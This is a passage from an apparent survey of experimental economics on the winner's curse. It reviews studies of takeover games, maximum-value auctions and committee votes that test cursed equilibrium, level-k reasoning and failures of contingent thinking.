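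Cursed rationalizability and cursed equilibrium predict the same bids in this auction, so the data cannot separate them either. Cohen and Li think which theory is better will depend on how much experience people have. Their own theory doesn't explain how people become less cursed.

### Estimates that rise under competition

All these theories assume that bidders estimate the prize correctly from their own signal and go wrong only in their reasoning about rivals. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, cast doubt on that assumption. Students at New York University bid in groups of four for lottery tickets. In one kind of auction, they knew the chance of winning the lottery but had only a signal of the prize. In the other, they knew the prize but had only a signal of the chance. The two auctions are equivalent in theory. For example, a ticket with a 50 per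 cent chance of a prize that the signal puts at $60 is worth $30, and so is a ticket for a $50 prize with a chance that the signal puts at 60 per cent.

When the size of the prize was uncertain, the students tended to bid even more than the naive rule recommends, but when the chance was uncertain, they bid at or slightly below the equilibrium level. Neither cursed equilibrium nor the level-k model predicts any difference between the two cases, because rivals' bids are equally informative in both.

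Three further experiments identified the cause of the difference. Students who priced the tickets outside an auction valued both kinds correctly. In an auction, they overestimated the value of tickets with uncertain prizes but not of those with uncertain chances. They also expected their rivals to bid high for the tickets with uncertain prizes, which discouraged them from lowering their own bids. They overbid less when the experimenters helped them estimate the tickets' value.

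This is another source of error, which arises before any reasoning about what winning means and seems to appear only under competition. It cannot explain every case of the curse, though, because when Fu and colleagues asked bidders in the last of the Beijing auctions what they thought the jar was worth, their estimates were accurate on average.

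## Buying a company from a better-informed seller

A bidder for an oil field has to weigh his own estimate, guess what his rivals know and predict how they will bid. A buyer in the takeover game has no rivals and no estimate of his own, but he can still suffer the winner's curse.

A company is worth some amount from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every amount equally likely. The owner knows the amount, but the buyer does not. The buyer is a better manager, so the company is worth 1.5 times as much to him as to the owner. He makes a single offer. The owner sells if the offer is at least what the company is worth to her, and otherwise keeps it. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, adapted this game from George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

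### Why the best offer is zero

Suppose the buyer offers 60. The owner sells only if the company is worth 60 or less to her, so the companies he can get for 60 are worth 30 to their owners on average, and 45 to him. He therefore loses 15 on average when she accepts. For any offer B up to 100, the average company he can buy is worth B/2 to its owner and 1.5 × B/2 = 3B/4 to him, so he loses B/4 on average when the owner accepts. His best offer is 0, even though the company is always worth more to him than to her.

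Buyers can easily miss the average loss because one purchase in three makes money. An offer of 60 makes a profit when the company is worth between 40 and 60 to the owner.

In most of the early experiments, the most common offers were between 50 and 75. When researchers asked people to write down their reasoning, a typical answer was that the average company is worth 50 to the seller and 75 to the buyer, so an offer of about 65 gives both a good profit. This is true of the average company, but the companies whose owners will accept 65 are worth less than 49 to the buyer on average.

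Cursed equilibrium, in which players neglect the link between others' actions and their information, explains part of this. A fully cursed buyer knows that the owner accepts an offer of B with probability B/100, but he thinks that any company he gets will be worth the overall average of 75 to him. He therefore maximises

B/100 × (75 − B),

which is highest when B is 37.5. He expects to gain about 14 and in fact loses about 3.5. A buyer who is only half cursed (χ = 1/2) offers 30. So no degree of cursedness produces an offer of 50, let alone 75.

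### Offers that are too low

In 1994 Charles Holt and Roger Sherman showed that changing the range of possible values can make buyers offer too little. Enjoyment of closing deals or gambling can't alone explain this, because it would always make people offer too much. A computer played the seller by a rule the buyers knew. Cohen and Li calculate the best offer and the fully cursed offer for each of the three versions of the experiment and compare them with what buyers did.

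| Value to the owner | Best offer | Cursed offer | Actual offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 to $6.00 | $3.00 | $3.56 | Above the cursed offer |
| $0.50 to $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.81 | Below the cursed offer |
| $1.00 to $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | Close to both |

When a buyer raises his offer, the companies he adds are better than any he could get before. In the second version, raising the offer from $0.81 to $1.00 adds companies worth between $1.22 and $1.50 to him. A cursed buyer thinks that a higher offer only makes a sale more likely, and that the company he gets will still be an average one, worth about $1.13, so he sees too little reason to raise his offer. In the first version the same mistake makes him pay too much, because the extra companies he could get by offering more than $3.00 are worse than the average he has in mind.

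Holt and Sherman chose the ranges so that the best offer earned an average of 12.5 cents in every version, and the cursed offer earned a little under 2 cents less in each of the first two. Buyers therefore had only a weak incentive to find the best offer, but careless buyers would have no reason to offer too much in one version and too little in the other.

### A deck of cards instead of a seller

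Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the seller from the takeover game. Their 388 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards on a screen, numbered from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them, and the participant then typed in a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, the participant paid the bid and received 1.5 times the number. Otherwise, nothing happened. Because there was no seller, participants could not go wrong by misjudging another person.

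Most people played 30 rounds with this deck and 30 with a simpler one, in which half the cards were 0 and half were 99. They saw the result of every round. They started with $15, and at the end the experimenters picked six rounds at random and paid or charged them ten cents a point.

Finding the best bid with the full deck takes some work. Bidding 60 instead of 59 gains 30 points if the card is exactly 60, but loses one point if it is any of the 60 lower cards. The simpler deck requires almost no arithmetic. A bid between 1 and 98 wins only the worthless cards, so a bid of 0 is always at least as good, which leaves only 0 and 99 to compare. A bid of 99 wins every card, gaining 49.5 half the time and losing 99 the other half, for an average loss of 24.75.

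Some people might avoid bidding 0 because it is boring. To allow for this, Charness and Levin gave 111 participants decks with 20 added to every card. The best bid is then 40 with the full deck and 20 with the simple one. Both bids make money on average, and people can bid too little as well as too much.

Charness and Levin also wrote two sets of instructions. The fuller set contained worked examples of bids and questions about what would happen with several different cards.

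| Cards | Instructions | Average bid | Share of bids that were best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99, played first | Short | 39 | 8% |
| 0 to 99, played second | Short | 36 | 21% |
| 0 to 99, played first | Full | 35 | 26% |
| 0 to 99, played second | Full | 29 | 40% |
| 0 or 99, played first | Short | 57 | 30% |
| 0 or 99, played second | Short | 60 | 33% |
| 0 or 99, played first | Full | 53 | 38% |
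| 0 or 99, played second | Full | 36 | 59% |
| 20 to 119 | Short | 63 | 2% |
| 20 to 119 | Full | 68 | 3% |
| 20 or 119 | Short | 52 | 49% |
| 20 or 119 | Full | 55 | 58% |

(The averages leave out a few bids above the top of the range.)

People overbid even though there was no seller. With the cards from 20 to 119, where the best bid was above 0, between 83 and 88 per cent of bids were too high, so boredom with bidding 0 can't be the main cause. Fuller instructions helped with every deck except the one from 20 to 119.

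Most of the average bids with the 0 to 99 deck are close to 37.5, the fully cursed bid, but this is weaker evidence for cursed equilibrium than it seems. In the group that bid 29 on average, 40 per cent of bids were 0, so the others averaged about 49. The group's average mixes very good bids with naive ones, and hardly anyone may have bid near it.

With the simple deck, people seemed to see that bids between 0 and 99 made no sense. Between 83 and 91 per cent of their bids were 0, 99 or 100 (a bid of 100 makes sense for someone unsure whether a tie wins). But a large share of people bid 99 or 100 rather than 0, so some lost more than they would have with the full deck. Someone who bids 68 with the full deck loses about 11.6 points a round on average. If they move up to 99 with the simple deck, they lose 24.75.

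### Treating the deck as a seller

Cursed equilibrium and the level-k model are theories about other players, so strictly they do not apply to a deck of cards. Charness and Levin applied them anyway by treating the deck as a seller who knows the card.

With the simple deck, a fully cursed buyer knows that a bid below 99 succeeds half the time and a bid of 99 always does, but he expects any card he wins to be worth the average, 1.5 × 49.5 = 74.25. He therefore expects to gain about 37, half of 74.25, by bidding 0 and to lose 24.75 by bidding 99. He bids 0, which is also the correct answer.

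A level-1 buyer thinks he faces a level-0 seller who accepts or refuses at random. Every bid then has the same chance of success, so he makes the lowest one, 0, with either deck. Level 0 could instead be an honest seller who sells whenever the price covers the value. In that case the level-1 buyer is right about the seller, and he again bids 0.

Each of these theories therefore predicts that everybody will bid 0 when the cards are 0 or 99, but in the groups in the table between 41 and 70 per cent of bids were above 0. The theories can't explain the bids of 99. A bid of 0 is poor evidence of sound reasoning in this game, because a fully cursed buyer would make it too.

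Eyster and Rabin had already suggested a looser reading of their model, in which people understand from the rules that higher offers are more likely to succeed but don't think through why, rather than holding a definite false belief about the seller. On this reading, an error with cards fits the spirit of the model even though it contradicts the model's predictions. Crawford and Iriberri answered that something like level-k might still describe people's first responses to any problem that is difficult in the same way as predicting another player, even if there is no opponent.

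Charness and Levin accepted that the ideas might extend to decisions made alone, but said it was unclear how. Another problem with the looser reading of cursed equilibrium is that someone who sees that higher bids succeed more often, but misses the link with value, would still bid 0 with the simple deck. Cohen and Li concede a similar limit in their own theory of cursed players. They think cursedness is one form of a broader error in reasoning that game theory will struggle to capture fully in a simple model.

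### The same bids as coin tosses

Perhaps the people who bid 99 understood the gamble and liked it. To test this, Charness and Levin rewrote four of the possible bids as bets on a coin toss and offered them to 86 people who had not played with the cards. The choices that matched the simple deck were:

- Get nothing, whatever the coin shows (a bid of 0).
- Get nothing or lose $3.30 (a bid of 33).
- Get nothing or lose $6.60 (a bid of 66).
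- Gain $4.95 or lose $9.90 (a bid of 99).

Of the 46 people who saw this list, 39 chose the first option and four chose the last. The other 40 saw bets that matched the cards 20 and 119, and 30 of them chose the best one. Altogether, 80 per cent chose the best option. Charness and Levin treat this as a rough upper limit, since the other 20 per cent may have enjoyed gambling with money the experimenters had given them.

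So a taste for risk can't explain most of the bids of 99. When the choice is presented as bets, people don't have to work out what a bid leads to with each card, and most choose correctly. The comparison isn't perfect, because people chose a bet once but bid 30 times with each deck. Someone who knew that 0 was best might still have bid 99 occasionally for excitement.

Bids barely changed over 30 rounds of practice, although people saw the result of each round. With the cards from 20 to 119, people who won nothing in one round raised their next bid 46 per cent of the time and lowered it 19 per cent of the time. After a loss, they lowered it 52 per cent of the time and raised it 17 per cent of the time. They also tended to lower it after a profit. These adjustments roughly cancelled out, so bids moved up and down without getting closer to 40. People who scored better on a short probability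 quiz made the best bid more often.

### Two possible companies or two real ones

When a company might be worth either of two amounts instead of one known amount, the buyer has more cases to consider and doesn't know which is real. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) separated these two changes in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*.

In their standard version, a company is worth either 20 or 120 to the seller, with equal probability, and 1.5 times as much to the buyer. The other version removes the uncertainty. There are two companies, one worth 20 to the seller and one worth 120, and the buyer makes a single offer that applies to both. He buys each company worth no more than his offer.

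| Offer | Profit on the company worth 20 | Profit on the company worth 120 | Total if both exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 (no sale) | 10 |
| 120 | −90 | 60 | −30 |

With one company of uncertain value, an offer of 20 earns 5 on average and an offer of 120 loses 15. These are half the totals for two companies, so the experimenters doubled the payoffs in the one-company version to make the stakes equal. An offer of 20 is better in both versions. The buyer has to consider the same four results in each, but with two real companies he can't work out what an offer of 120 earns without counting the loss on the cheap one.

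The subjects were American workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk. Of these, 188 made offers for one company with two possible values, and 183 made offers for two companies, one with each value. They played 20 rounds with different pairs of values, the two values in each pair being far apart. They then played five rounds in which the two values were close together, such as 50 and 54, so that the higher offer was best whatever a person's attitude to risk. They saw no results between rounds. Subjects counted as choosing optimally only if they offered exactly the lower value in rounds 16 to 20 and exactly the higher value in rounds 21 to 25. This rule excludes people who always pick the smaller number without thinking.

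Only 19.7 per cent of participants passed this test with one uncertain company, compared with 41.5 per cent with two real ones. The difference was smaller for individual offers. In the first ten rounds, 42 per cent of offers matched the lower value with one uncertain company and 52 per cent did with two real ones. So certainty seems to have improved people's consistency more than their chance of getting any single offer right.

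Risk-taking doesn't explain the gap. At the end, everyone chose between pairs of gambles that matched a low and a high offer. About 69 per cent never took the riskier one, and allowing for these choices left the gap between the versions almost unchanged. Even in the five rounds where the higher offer was best for everybody, 65 per cent of people with two real companies always made that offer, against 48 per cent of those with one uncertain company.

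### What people forget to mention

Before the final tasks, the subjects wrote advice for a future player about the values 20 and 120. They earned money if that player found their advice the most helpful and then did well. Of the advice about two real companies, 53 per cent mentioned all four results in the table, at least in passing, compared with 27 per cent of the advice about one uncertain company. In the standard version, 52 per cent of the subjects who mentioned all four results had passed the strict test, compared with 8 per cent of the others. When Martínez-Marquina and colleagues allowed for whether the advice mentioned all four results, the gap between the two versions shrank by more than half.

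Some people wrote only about the large gain from buying the valuable company. In the standard version, most of them had made high offers or switched between high and low ones. But when they later saw the offers of 20 and 120 written as gambles, 62.5 per cent of them preferred the one that matched 20. This is good evidence that they had not wanted the gamble they had been taking, but had thought about only one of its two results.

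The advice is an imperfect record of what subjects thought about when they chose. They may have left out things they knew, and because they wrote it after choosing, they could have worked out a justification while writing. But subjects whose advice covered all four results also did better afterwards, when they played ten rounds of the version they had not yet seen.

Reading such advice seems to help only when there are two real companies. Before starting, 81 new players read five pieces of advice each. Of those with two real companies, 73 per cent passed the strict test, compared with 24 per cent of those with one uncertain company, who did not do much better than people who had read no advice. The groups were small, and the experimenters had recruited them mainly to give the advisers someone to advise.

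A theory Shengwu Li proposed in 2017 also predicts the gap. It holds that people easily recognise a best option when its worst result is at least as good as the best result of any alternative. With two real companies, an offer of 20 passes this test because it earns 10 for certain, while an offer of 120 loses 30 for certain. With one uncertain company, an offer of 20 fails the test because it may earn nothing, while an offer of 120 may earn 60. Martínez-Marquina and colleagues doubt that this account is quite right, because comparing best and worst results requires having all the results in mind, and their subjects often did not seem to.

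### How much it explains

Niederle and Vespa use these experiments to define a failure of contingent thinking. A contingency is an event that could occur, such as the company being worth 20. People fail at contingent thinking, in this sense, only if they choose badly unless the presentation points them to the contingencies that matter. Those who choose badly even then must have some other difficulty. The definition also applies to problems that don't involve buying, such as committee votes.

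Failing to think through contingencies explains only part of the errors in the takeover game. About 80 people in 100 failed the strict test with one company of uncertain value, and about 59 in 100 still failed with two companies of known value. Nearly three quarters of the failures therefore remained without the uncertainty.

Some of the remaining failures come from difficulty in handling two values at once. To measure this, Martínez-Marquina and colleagues gave another 428 people a single company whose value they knew. The best offer is then that value, and 63 per cent made it in all of the last ten rounds. On these figures, about 22 of the 80 failures per 100 people come from uncertainty, 21 come from having two values, and 37 happen even with one known value. Uncertainty accounts for about half of the failures if those 37 are excluded. In stricter comparisons, such as one that leaves out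 everyone who took a risky gamble, its share is between 40 and 44 per cent.

The 37 are hard to interpret. They had no seller to misjudge and no hidden value to think about, so neither a false belief nor a failure of contingent thinking can be the reason. The strict test may overstate their number, since a single mistake in ten rounds meant failing it. About 9 per cent of the people with one known company offered more than its value every time, and some of them may have believed that an offer had to exceed the value to succeed.

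## The maximum-value auction

Charness and Levin's buyers overbid even when a deck of cards replaced the seller, so false beliefs about a seller can't have caused their mistakes. But the experiment doesn't show what goes wrong when bidders face real rivals. It had no version with human sellers, its subjects were buying a company rather than bidding in an auction, and people may think differently when another person is involved. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010), in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?*, raised these doubts and designed an auction to address them.

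### The rules and the right bid

Two bidders each see a private signal, a whole number from 0 to 10. Every number is equally likely, and the signals are independent. The prize is worth the higher of the two signals to both bidders, so if the signals are 4 and 7, it is worth 7 to whoever wins. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, with ties settled at random.

In equilibrium, each player bids their own signal. Ivanov and colleagues show that this is the only strategy left after two rounds of removing weakly dominated bids (bids that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse).

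Suppose your signal is 4. The prize is worth at least 4, and your bid affects only whether you win, not what you pay. Bidding 3 instead of 4 can therefore only make you miss a prize you would have won for less than its value. There is also no reason to bid more than 10, because the prize is never worth more than that. The first round removes all these bids.

Now suppose that nobody bids below their signal, and that your signal is 4 but you consider bidding 7 instead of 4. This matters only if the other bid is between 4 and 7. The other bidder's signal can't be higher than their bid, so the prize is worth no more than the price you would pay. You break even at best, so the second round removes every bid above your signal. You don't need probabilities for this argument, only some trust that the other bidder won't bid below their signal.

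A bidder who learns nothing from winning works out the value from her own signal alone. If her signal is x, the other signal is x or lower in x + 1 cases out of 11, and the prize is then worth x. In the other cases it is worth the other signal. The average is

[x(x + 1) + the sum of the numbers from x + 1 to 10] / 11 = (x² + x + 110)/22.

With a signal of 4, the item's expected value is (20 + 45)/11, or 5.91. A level-1 bidder, who thinks the other person bids at random, bids this amount, as does a fully cursed bidder, who ignores the link between the other person's bid and signal. A half-cursed bidder bids halfway between 4 and 5.91, or 4.95.

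If two people who use the formula have signals of 4 and 3, the one with 4 wins and pays 5.55 for a prize worth 4. Over all pairs of signals, the winner earns 0.91 on average, compared with 3.64 if both bid their signals.

Bidding above your signal makes sense only if you might beat someone whose signal is higher than yours but who bid less than that signal. Both theories therefore explain overbidding by assuming that bidders believe their opponent makes weakly dominated bids, and an experimenter can make that belief very hard to hold.

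### Bidding against yourself

Ivanov and colleagues ran the auction with 134 students at Ohio State University. In the first part, each student bid 11 times, once with each possible signal, against a different anonymous student each time. They saw no results, so they could not learn from earlier rounds.

In the second part, each student bid 11 more times, this time against a computer. Each student knew that the computer would draw a signal and make the same bid the student had made with that signal in the first part.

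Someone who overbid in the first part because of a false belief should now bid less. Suppose a student had followed the formula for every signal. The computer then never bids less than 5, so with a signal of 4 her best reply is any bid below 5, which is certain to lose. If she bids 5.91 again, she beats the computer whenever its signal is 3 or lower and pays between 5 and 5.55 for a prize worth 4. Students might have forgotten their earlier bids, so in one version of the experiment the screen displayed them.

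In another version, nobody could bid below their signal in either part. Bidders could therefore no longer get a bargain from an opponent who had a high signal but bid low, so anyone who accepted the rule had no reason to bid above their own signal. If beliefs cause overbidding, it should be rarer and smaller in this version, even in the first part.

The experimenters classified a student as an overbidder if at least six of the 11 bids were more than 0.25 above the signal but no higher than 10.

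| Version | Students | Overbidders against people | Still overbidders against own bids | Moved to bidding their signal or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62 | 25 | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier bids on screen | 46 | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| No bids below signal | 26 | 19 | 14 | 3 |

(The remaining overbidders started bidding above 10 or fitted no class.)

More than half of the overbidders in each version continued to overbid when playing against their own earlier bids, and their median bids did not fall. In the ordinary version, only 23 per cent of these students' bids in the second part were best replies to their earlier bids, and the students gave up an average of $2.81 in expected profit. The share of best replies was 15 per cent in the version that showed students their earlier bids, so seeing them did not help.

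Banning low bids did not reduce overbidding either. In the first part, 60.5 per cent of bids were overbids under the ban, compared with 42.8 per cent in the other two versions. Some of this increase probably came from students who would otherwise have bid too little. The average size of the overbids was almost the same with and without the ban. This comparison is based on a single session of 26 students.

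The students' beliefs also don't explain many of the other bids. In the ordinary version, 31 per cent of the students bid below their signal or above 10 in most of their first 11 auctions, and hardly any belief could justify such bids.

Ivanov and colleagues concluded that beliefs probably do not drive the winner's curse, at least when people are new to an auction, but they left defenders of the belief-based theories three possible replies. Bidders might follow a fixed rule of thumb, such as "bid what the prize is worth on average, given my signal", and so behave as if they held cursed beliefs without holding any. They might also overlook the link between bids and signals even when the bids are their own. Or cursed equilibrium might describe people who know how others bid but fail to revise their estimate of the prize when they think about winning, which would make it a theory of poor reasoning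 rather than of false beliefs.

### Does the test work?

Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A comment on "Can relaxation of beliefs rationalize the winner's curse?"*, objected that this conclusion came from misusing the theories. They argued in part that the theories do not clearly predict what Ivanov and colleagues said they predict. The level-k model does not apply to a computer that follows a known rule, so it makes no prediction about the second part, and the students' bids there can't refute it.

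They also criticised how the experimenters sorted bidders into types. Under a broader definition, the students who counted as overbidders clearly overbid in the second part with only four of the 11 signals. They concluded that belief-based models don't necessarily imply less overbidding against oneself, and that such models fit some of the students' behaviour.

The point about level-k defends the model but leaves a problem. If people best respond to their beliefs, they should still do so when they know the rule they face, whatever theory explains their beliefs in other games. The criticism of the sorting is more damaging because it casts doubt on whether overbidding really persisted. A student can be classed as an overbidder even when her bid is a best reply. If she followed the formula in the first part, then with a signal of 7 her best reply to her own earlier bidding is any bid from 6.92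 to 7.54, so a bid of 7.50 is optimal, but the experimenters would count it as an overbid. Such cases can't fully explain the result, though, since fewer than a quarter of the persistent overbidders' bids were best replies.

Ivanov and colleagues derived the cursed bids for signals that can take any value, and only suspected that the result held for the auction the students actually played, with whole-number signals and bids in cents. In a supplement, Costa-Gomes and Shimoji proved that it does hold for fully cursed bidders, who bid within a cent of the formula. They also showed that analogy-based expectation equilibrium, in which players lump different situations together, leads to the same bids.

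### Mistakes that cost nothing

Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, defended the belief-based theories differently, by still assuming that people hold wrong beliefs but no longer assuming that they respond to those beliefs perfectly.

Overbidding in this auction may cost nothing. Suppose your signal is 4 and the other person bids her own signal. If you bid 4, you win when her signal is lower and earn 0.91 on average. If you bid a million, you earn the same on average, because you also win when her signal is higher but then pay exactly what the prize is worth. If you bid 2, your average profit falls to 0.73. People who make cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones will therefore overbid more often than they underbid. Once many people overbid, underbidding also becomes cheap, because a bid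 equal to a low signal rarely wins anyway.

This also explains why bids need not fall when people play against themselves. If someone bid close to her signals in the first part, every bid at or above her signal is now equally good against her own earlier bids, so her bids may drift upwards. Someone who bid wildly probably pays little attention to payoffs and will go on bidding wildly.

Camerer and colleagues repeated the version with the earlier bids on screen, using 46 students at Caltech. Median bids were between 3 and 5 for signals below 5 and slightly above the signal for higher ones, and they were similar in both parts. The Caltech students bid much less than those at Ohio State, where 27 per cent of the students in the two versions without the ban on low bids bid 100 or more at least once, and 2 per cent of bids were the maximum of a million.

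Camerer and colleagues used the first part to estimate how sharply each student responded to differences in payoff, then predicted that student's bids in the second part. For 36 of the 46 students, these predictions did far better than ones that assumed near-perfect replies to the student's own earlier bids. They also did better for 93 of 108 students in the Ohio State data.

The next two models added wrong beliefs to noisy choice. The scale for fit runs from 0 (no better than assuming random bids) to 1 (a perfect match). For the Caltech students' first part, noisy choice alone scored 0.54, compared with 0.58 when cursed beliefs were added and 0.59 when level-k beliefs were added. Both improvements were small but statistically significant. The best-fitting degree of cursedness, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.2 at Caltech and 0.5 at Ohio State. For 31 of the 46 Caltech students, there was not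 enough evidence to tell which of the three models fitted best.

The success of these models is weaker evidence for the belief-based theories than it may seem. When Camerer and colleagues assumed that all the Ohio State students responded to payoffs with the same precision, they estimated that precision at exactly zero, which means random bidding. The model fits those students only because it allows some of them to be almost indifferent to payoffs. Camerer and colleagues agree that all the theories fail badly if people always best respond to their beliefs. In their model, cursed bidders also remain cursed when a computer plays their own bids against them, because they know the computer's rule but still fail to connect its bids with its signals. That is hard to describe as a false belief about another person.

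### Stating the bad news in the rules

Koch and Penczynski varied the reasoning and the beliefs separately. Their auction has two bidders and a prize worth between 25 and 225. One bidder's signal is 3 above the value and the other's is 3 below it, but neither knows which they have. Each can bid at most 8 above or below their signal, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. If both bid the same distance from their signals, the one with the higher signal wins a prize worth 3 less than that signal. So if both bid 2 below their signals, the winner loses 1. In equilibrium, both bid 8 below.

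The transformed game has no signals. Both players know that the prize has one of two values, 6 apart. A player who outbids the other by 6 or more wins for certain and is equally likely to get either value. If the bids are closer together, the winner is chosen at random and gets the lower value. The best replies and the equilibrium are the same as in the auction, but players now learn from the rules that a narrow win brings the lower value, which bidders in the auction have to work out for themselves.

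Players faced either another person or a computer, which bid exactly its signal (or, in the transformed game, the average of the two values). The experimenters told them the computer's rule. Koch and Penczynski compared how often winners lost money:

| Opponent | Auction | Transformed game |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 61% | 32% |
| Computer with a known rule | 45% | 13% |

Each change helped, and together they removed most of the losses. Koch and Penczynski concluded that working out what winning implies is at least as great an obstacle as forming beliefs about other bidders.

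Part of the players' difficulty with beliefs may be that they didn't form any about how their opponent would bid. In the auction, 27 of 50 people gave a good reply to the computer, but 17 of them had just bid less than 3 below their signal against another person, which is weakly dominated. They could reply to a bidding rule when they had one, but apparently did not come up with one themselves. This may explain why playing against a computer helped in Koch and Penczynski's experiment but not in Ivanov and colleagues', since "it bids its signal" is a much simpler rule to reply to than a list of one's own 11 bids.

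One weakness of the transformation is that it removes the private signals as well as the need to reason about winning. Koch and Penczynski argue that this makes no practical difference, since few of their subjects thought about what signal the other person had. They also describe a 2012 experiment in which Dan Levin and Philipp Reiss built the bad news about winning into the price the winner paid, yet the winner's curse persisted.

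### Telling bidders that they have won

A less drastic change is to keep the auction the same and tell people how it turned out. Moser (2019), in *Hypothetical thinking and the winner's curse*, did this with 72 people in Regensburg. They played a version of the wallet game, in which the prize is worth the sum of the two bidders' signals. Each signal was a whole number from 0 to 10 or from 50 to 60, so the naive bid is a bidder's own signal plus 30.

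With a low signal, a naive bidder wins only if the other signal is low too. The prize is then worth at most 20, but he pays at least 30 if his rival also bids naively. With a high signal, he can lose an auction that he could have won at a profit. In the first 15 rounds, 59 per cent of winners with low signals lost money, and 56 per cent of losers with high signals missed a chance to profit.

Everyone then played the same 15 auctions again, this time against the other person's recorded bids. About half of them learned whether their earlier bid had been higher or lower than the other person's, information that would be of no use to a cursed bidder.

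Many people used the information. When they learned they had won with a low signal, they lowered 79 per cent of their bids, and 47 per cent of their new bids were then in a range that Moser considered sophisticated, compared with 11 per cent for people who received no information. But people responded badly when the meaning of the information was less clear. After learning they had lost with a low signal, they raised 83 per cent of their bids, although winning with a low signal usually meant losing money. Across all the auctions, people who received the information earned no more than those who didn't.

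Moser takes this as evidence that people struggle mainly to identify the events they should think about, rather than to form beliefs about the other bidder. The evidence is not quite decisive, because 91 per cent of those who received no information also changed at least one bid. Some of the revisions must therefore have been second thoughts or noise.

Moser also describes a 2016 study by Dan Levin, James Peck and Asen Ivanov that used Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until a bidder stops it and buys. In theory this is the same as a first-price sealed-bid auction, since each bidder only has to choose a price. But a bidder who stops a Dutch clock knows that he has made the highest bid. Bidders did better with this clock than with a silent one, which ran until the last person had stopped it, so that nobody knew when they stopped it whether they had won. Results did not differ significantly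 between the two clocks in private-value auctions, where bidders learn nothing about the item's value from winning, as one would expect if the ordinary clock helped people to think about what winning meant.

Levin, Peck and Ivanov also gave the bidders a questionnaire before the auctions. It separately measured how well they updated probabilities from evidence and how well they reasoned about problems without probabilities. People who scored higher on either skill were better at avoiding the winner's curse, so contingent thinking may be only part of what bidders need in this auction.

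### Copies of oneself and living rivals

In *Decomposing the winner's curse* (2025), Lea Nagel, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa also had subjects bid against copies of themselves, and the results were again evidence against the false-belief explanation. Cohen and Li list it among the experiments that trace much of the curse to failures of contingent thinking.

Cohen and Li suggest that a cursed bidder treats the prize as if it had a private value. She considers how her own signal affects what the prize is worth to her, and how the other bidder's signal affects his bid, but does not connect the two. In the maximum-value auction, a bidder with a signal of 4 would then value the prize at 5.91 and bid that amount against anyone. She would have no reason to change her bid when her opponent became a copy of herself, or when the rules banned low bids. This fits the persistent overbidding in Ivanov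 and colleagues' experiment, but not the bids of a million.

Other evidence suggests that people do bid differently against computers. Maskin, Bos and colleagues (2008), in *The Value of Victory*, found that people bid close to the rational level against a computer but suffered the winner's curse against other people. They argued that the curse has social origins, because people value beating a human rival and will pay for it.

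If so, Koch and Penczynski's subjects may have bid less against a computer partly because they enjoyed beating it less, and not only because they knew its rule. But the pleasure of winning can't easily explain why the transformed game reduced losses among human players, who had just as much reason to enjoy winning. Nor can it explain underbidding. In the first part of Moser's experiment, people missed a profitable purchase in 17 per cent of auctions with high signals, almost exactly as often as they won at a loss with low ones.

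Ivanov and colleagues' overbidders are also difficult to fit into this account, since they kept overbidding when there was no longer anyone to beat. Each bidder faced a computer that repeated her own earlier bids, which makes it harder to argue that the computer still felt like a human rival.

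## Committee votes

A committee member's vote changes the outcome only when the other votes leave the decision to her. Economists call such a vote pivotal. The fact that her vote is pivotal may be evidence about the right choice, so she should consider what it implies, just as a bidder in a common-value auction should consider what winning would imply about the prize.

### When a vote counts

Niederle and Vespa give a simple example. A jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and the experimenter draws one without showing it to you. You and two computers form a committee that guesses the ball's colour by majority vote, and you win a prize if the guess is right. You know that one computer always votes red and that the other sees the ball and votes for its colour.

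| Ball | Chance | Computers' votes | If you vote red | If you vote blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 70% | Red, red | Win | Win |
| Blue | 30% | Red, blue | Lose | Win |

Your vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue. So although the ball is probably red, voting blue always wins, while voting red wins 70 per cent of the time.

A fully cursed voter mistakenly votes red. She knows that the second computer votes blue three times in ten but ignores the link between its vote and the colour of the ball. If she votes blue, she therefore expects the committee to choose red 70 per cent of the time and blue 30 per cent of the time, whatever the ball's colour, and so to be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent of cases. If she votes red, she correctly expects to win 70 per cent of the time.

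### Voting before and after the computers

Esponda and Vespa (2014), in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, had people vote alongside two computers for 45 rounds on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar. The jar held ten balls, and the number of red ones varied. If the ball was red, both computers voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability between 10 and 90 per cent, and otherwise red. A person's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only when the ball was blue, so blue was always the right vote. A correct committee decision paid $2.

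Some people voted without knowing the computers' votes, and others saw them first. Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, report that 22 per cent of those who did not know the computers' votes always voted blue, while 76 per cent of those who saw them voted blue whenever the computers disagreed. Most of the others voted for the more common colour in the jar.

False beliefs about other voters cannot explain the errors, since everyone knew the computers' rules. Most people could also work out what a split between the computers meant once they saw one. When the computers agreed, almost everyone said they did not mind which way they voted, so they understood that their vote was irrelevant.

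Practice at voting after the computers had voted taught people little about voting blind. Only about 20 per cent of those with 90 rounds of this practice voted correctly when they went back to voting blind. Feedback helped more, and 50 per cent of blind voters voted correctly after 40 rounds of detailed results.

But seeing the votes changes the stakes as well as the reasoning. If seven of the ten balls are red and each computer votes blue half the time when the ball is blue, the computers disagree in 15 per cent of rounds. Voting red then costs a blind voter 30 cents on average, but it costs $2 to a voter who has just seen the computers disagree. The test was also harder for blind voters, who had to vote blue in every round to pass it.

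### Changing only the words

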